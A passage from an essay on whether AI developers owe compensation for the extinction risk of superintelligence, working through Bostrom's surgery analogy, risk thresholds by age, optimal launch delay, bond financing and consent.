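A government could make later people pay by borrowing, whether or not they owe anything. Suppose the United States sold bonds to give every American $10,000 now, which is Jones's price for a 0.1% risk. The payments would total $3.4 trillion. If the government repaid the bonds after 30 years with 4% annual interest, it would owe about $32,400 for each original payment. If the population stayed the same and AI had made output per person ten times higher, the repayment would be about 4% of one year's output. With ordinary growth of 2% a year, it would be 21%.

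If AI killed everyone, nobody would repay the bonds, but no lender would be alive to collect. Lenders who feared this would want higher interest, since they would rather spend their money while they could. People who doubted the danger would accept lower interest, and some of the money they lent would go to people who feared it.

Borrowing can't bring goods back from the future, however, so whatever people buy with the money must come from what the economy produces now. When the bonds fall due, later taxpayers will mostly be paying bondholders alive at the same time. Later people as a group will be poorer only if the borrowing has left them with less, such as fewer power plants, or with debts to foreigners.

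They also never agreed to the loan, and most of them can't vote on it because they haven't been born. A government can't justify the loan by saying that people born in 2060 would have agreed to give up 4% of one year's output for a world ten times richer, unless a developer can also justify endangering Theusch by saying that he would have accepted the danger if offered enough.

The government could at least make repayment depend on the gains. The bonds might fall due only if output per person had doubled, so a generation that AI hadn't enriched would owe nothing. Lenders would want more interest in return for the risk of not being repaid.

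Borrowing against shares that developers had already handed over would be fairer still. Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, about twice the $3.4 trillion loan, and the government could repay the bonds from company profits. Theusch would get his $10,000 before the danger, and AI investors would bear most of the cost. Later taxpayers would pay only if the value of the shares fell below the debt.

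## Superintelligence as risky surgery: whether the expected benefit cancels the claim

Theusch can't claim full compensation from a developer whose work leaves him no worse off, and advanced AI might leave him much better off, perhaps mostly in ways other than money. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with badly blocked arteries can go home and probably die within months, or risk dying on the operating table for a chance of many healthy years. Everyone alive is in a similar position, because aging or disease will kill them within decades unless medicine improves enormously, and superintelligence might improve it that much. Bostrom therefore rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette, where a player gains nothing by surviving.

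Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves future generations for later work. This omission is a serious gap in an argument about policy, since extinction would also prevent future people from being born. The gap matters less for compensation, because only people who exist can be exposed to a risk and claim compensation for it.

### The 97% limit

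Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence works, doctors might hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. People would then live another 1,400 years on average (roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007), and most would die in accidents or violence. If $x$ is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

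$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40.$$

This is true for any $x$ below $1-40/1400$, or about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much longer people would live, and Bostrom later said in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the figure of 1,400 years was somewhat arbitrary. If success gave people 60 years instead, the limit would be $1-40/60$, or 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67%. But most of the risk estimates given earlier, including Hinton's 10% to 20%, are below even the 33% limit.

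These limits treat every year of life as equally valuable, but as Bostrom points out, few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying on the spot. If each extra year is worth less to someone who already has many, the 97% limit falls to 93% and the 33% limit to 26%, based on a typical figure from health economics for that decline. Impatience has a larger effect, lowering the limits to 44% and 15% if people value each year 3% less than the year before.

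In Jones's model, no amount of extra consumption could make up for a risk above about 14%. Bostrom's limits can be much higher because they include longer life, which money can't currently buy.

### Waiting for a better surgeon

A heart patient can also postpone the operation until it is safer, at the risk of dying first. Bostrom models the same choice for superintelligence. If a launch today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and safety research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But in the model, someone expected to live 40 more years has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year and missing an 80% chance of a very long life. This reduces their chance of a very long life by 2 points, so waiting barely helps, and the best delay is only eight months.

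The best delay changes with the starting risk, the speed of safety research and people's patience:

| Yearly cut in risk | Risk today | Best delay | Best delay if people discount the future by 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | None | None |
| None | 50% | None | Never launch |
| 1% | 50% | None | 29 years |
| 10% | 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 20% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
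| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |

Fast safety research shortens the wait because the work is soon finished. Very slow research can also make waiting pointless, because people die in the meantime and the launch gets hardly any safer. Discounting the future lengthens many of the delays because the centuries after a successful launch count for less. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, people who discount the future may want to launch sooner.

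The model probably exaggerates the harm of a short wait. If everyone had a 2.5% chance of dying each year, about 200 million people would die annually. Bostrom's own figure is 170,000 deaths a day, which is 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the population. At that rate, a year's wait in the first example would lose about 0.6 points instead of 2, and the best delay would be several years instead of eight months.

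Bostrom also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then test that system directly. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for almost four months and 25% a year for the following year. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which cuts it to about 10%. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has had such a system to test. Bostrom sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says that the analysis doesn't support any particular policy. A badly run pause could push the work into military projects or less careful countries.

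### From longer lives to a smaller debt

A developer could use Bostrom's surgery argument to answer Theusch's claim for compensation, though Bostrom himself doesn't argue that developers owe people nothing for the risk. An American man of 58 has about 22 years left on average. If success would add 20 years and the risk of dying in the launch is 10%, his expected years rise from 22 to about 38. The launch already leaves him better off in expectation, so full compensation would be zero.

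The expected benefit would not reduce market compensation to zero. Someone who gains from a deal can still bargain for a share of the other side's profit, and developers hope to profit enormously.

The benefit also has to reach Theusch. Bostrom's models give everyone the longer life, but superintelligence could find a cure for aging that Theusch can't afford. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires got the 1,400 years. The world's average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours. If Theusch were certain to gain 20 years, that would justify any risk up to 48%. If he had only a 50% chance of getting the treatment, the limit would be 31%. A promise of treatment, like a promised share of AI's profits, is worth little unless somebody can enforce it, so a developer that wants to count the treatment against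 its debt should have to guarantee it to him.

Theusch might also get some of those years without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine or weaker AI would add 10 years anyway, superintelligence adds only the other 10, and his limit falls from 48% to 24%. Bostrom agrees that such medical progress would be a reason to wait longer, though the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is.

### Grandmother and granddaughter

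If a person has $L$ years left and success adds $G$ years, launching raises their life expectancy only when the risk is below $G/(L+G)$. For the same gain, the limit is lower for people with more years left. The table assumes that success adds 20 years for everyone.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk at which the person gains | The same, with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 60 (about age 20) | 25% | 9% |
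| 40 | 33% | 15% |
| 22 (Theusch) | 48% | 29% |
| 10 (about age 78) | 67% | 51% |

Suppose the risk is 30%, and a woman of 78 has a granddaughter of 20. The grandmother's expected years rise from 10 to 21, while the granddaughter's fall from 60 to 56. Together they gain 7 years, so a government that looked only at the total would approve the launch. But the grandmother's gain does not compensate the granddaughter, who could still claim compensation from the developer. She would be no worse off in expectation only if success added about 26 years to her life instead of 20.

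Bostrom recognizes this conflict and thinks that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would then have a reason to hurry. It also means that a healthy, comfortable 20-year-old could have a large claim to compensation while a 78-year-old with cancer has none. The cancer patient would get nothing because she can expect to gain from the launch, not because her life counts for less, though the result looks unkind. It would be wrong to refuse her payment if she couldn't get the treatment.

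A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised a more extreme version of the problem with averages. Bostrom says in a footnote that the 97% can also be read as the share of humanity that dies, rather than the chance that everyone does. The simple formula would then justify killing almost 97% of people so that the rest could live 1,400 years. If exactly 3% survived, the average remaining life would be 42 years, two more than today. The commenter thought nearly everyone would find this horrible, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone is even worse because it would probably leave nobody to carry on.

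Bostrom answered that the simple model was meant to show only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is "acceptable". The model leaves out how the years are distributed and how much people value extra ones. Bostrom also suggested that killing people chosen by lottery might be morally different from letting technology advance, even with the same expected result. This is a fair defense of the paper, but a developer that used the simple model to argue that it owes no compensation would have to assume that life expectancy settles the question, which Bostrom denies.

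Life expectancy also leaves out what people want for others. Theusch may care more about his family outliving him than about getting another 20 years himself. Bostrom replies that people's concern for their children is a reason to wait, while concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry, so the two might cancel out. But not wanting humanity to end is another reason to wait, and concern for parents doesn't cancel it. The commenter who objected to the 97% figure estimated how much this reason could matter in the earlier example, where a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations, the best delay rises from eight months to 11 years. The risk at launch would then be about 6% instead of 19%, and people could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

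### Compared with what?

Whether a developer has made someone worse off depends on what would otherwise have happened. Suppose developers could launch today at a 10% risk, or wait a year and launch at 5%. Success again adds 20 years. The figures below are expected years of life and assume rough American death rates for the year of waiting.

| | Never launch | Launch today at 10% | Wait a year and launch at 5% |
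|---|---|---|---|
| Granddaughter, 20 | 60 | 72 | 76 |
| Theusch, 58 | 22 | 38 | 39.5 |
| Grandmother, 78 | 10 | 27 | 27 |

If the alternative is never launching, all three gain from a launch today and nobody is owed full compensation. If the alternative is waiting a year, the granddaughter loses four years from a launch today and Theusch loses about a year and a half. The grandmother neither gains nor loses much, since she might well die during the wait.

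The risk Theusch faces should be compared with the risk he would have faced if the developer had taken the safest reasonable course. If Theusch could choose the comparison himself, he could imagine a launch with no risk at all, and every developer would owe him for the entire danger. The developer shouldn't get to choose either. Suppose a patient will certainly die without an operation, and the surgeon doubles the risk of death during it from 5% to 10% by not washing his hands. The surgeon can't excuse himself by saying that even dirty surgery was better than none, because he could have washed his hands.

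For a developer, that would usually mean waiting as long as the added safety was worth the delay, and then launching. By that standard, a developer that launched today would owe Theusch for about a year and a half of life, or about $375,000 at the $250,000 a year in Jones's model. A developer that waited would owe him nothing by the same standard, even though he would still face a 5% risk. McCarthy holds that people can owe compensation for a risk they were right to impose. But in his drug example, the owner gains nothing from losing the drug, whereas Theusch might gain 20 more years of life.

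A developer could reply that it had no real choice, because a competitor would have launched if it had waited. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead, so it couldn't hold the others back for a year by waiting alone. This might reduce what one developer owes for failing to wait, but it can't excuse all of them, because if each could blame the others, nobody would owe Theusch anything for a danger they had created together. The group's conduct is better compared with what its members could have done by agreement, perhaps with governments enforcing it.

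The comparison with waiting weakens Theusch's case if the delay is too long. A 78-year-old who would otherwise have lived to take the cure is worse off under a ten-year pause. She can fairly ask voters to consider that, but her position differs from Theusch's because a pause leaves her with the illnesses she already had, while a launch exposes him to a new danger that somebody chose to create.

### Permission to operate

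It is wrong for a surgeon, however skilled, to operate on a competent adult who has refused, even if the refusal is foolish and the patient might live longer with the operation. So even if superintelligence would improve Theusch's prospects on any comparison, he could complain that nobody asked him.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström makes this objection to Bostrom, whose paper doesn't discuss consent. Häggström is 58, like Theusch. If success added 20 years, he would gain several years on average from a launch with a 20% risk, yet he calls the case for rushing "abhorrent". He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. People might answer differently after a bad diagnosis, but we can't infer what a person would agree to from their life expectancy.

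A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the surgery comparison ignores the patient's wishes. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the odds can help him make it. This is reasonable, but it limits what a developer can conclude from the argument. A doctor who expects surgery to help has a reason to offer it but still needs the patient's permission to start.

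Häggström's taxi passengers could easily refuse to jump the drawbridge, because it would have saved them only five minutes. Suppose instead that one passenger is having a heart attack and the hospital is on the other side. The jump might now be in her interest, and she might beg the driver to try. Her healthy sister would take the same risk for no benefit to herself. The driver can't help one passenger without endangering the other. Superintelligence would likewise expose eight billion people to a shared risk, whether or not they stood to benefit.

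Some risks are too small to need permission. Häggström wouldn't object to a maneuver with a 1 in $10^{30}$ chance of killing him, which is far less than the danger of crossing a street. At some higher level of risk, people start to object. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name *Faust parameter*, after the scholar who made a deal with the devil, for the highest chance of extinction from AI that a person would accept. He put his own at 2%. Below that, he wouldn't consider the risk enough reason to halt AI, because humanity faces so many other threats that AI might save us from.

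Some people find a 2% risk shockingly high, but it is far below the 97% limit and below every limit in the table of ages. Aaronson's figure may reflect a concern for humanity's future, which a calculation based on his own remaining years would leave out. His figure also doesn't determine what risk Theusch should accept. If Theusch's Faust parameter is 0.1%, Aaronson's willingness to go higher doesn't give a developer the right to endanger Theusch, just as one passenger's willingness to take a risk doesn't give a taxi driver the right to endanger the others.

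Häggström accepts, though, that the medical rule doesn't fit projects on this scale, because giving everyone a veto would stop them all. A heart patient who refuses surgery mainly affects himself, but Theusch's refusal would also deny the grandmother her treatment.

Häggström's middle position is that developers should have approval from a solid majority of the world's people before they build superintelligence. In the fall 2026 poll, 64% of Americans said AI's development was too fast, which suggests that developers don't have that approval in the United States. But the question was about speed, and someone who wants slower development might still vote for a launch after a few years of safety work. Americans are also only about 4% of the people at risk. A proper vote would have to put a particular plan to people everywhere, with an honest estimate of its dangers, and no existing institution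 could hold one.

A vote would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but the people who voted against the launch would not have consented to it. If 60% of the world approved, the other 40%, about 3.2 billion people, would face a danger they had rejected or were too young to vote on. The children among them would have the most years to lose. The majority's approval might give developers permission to go ahead, but it wouldn't show that the launch was in the interest of the people who lost the vote. Those whose prospects the launch worsened would still have a claim to full compensation, and the rest could still ask for a share of the profits.
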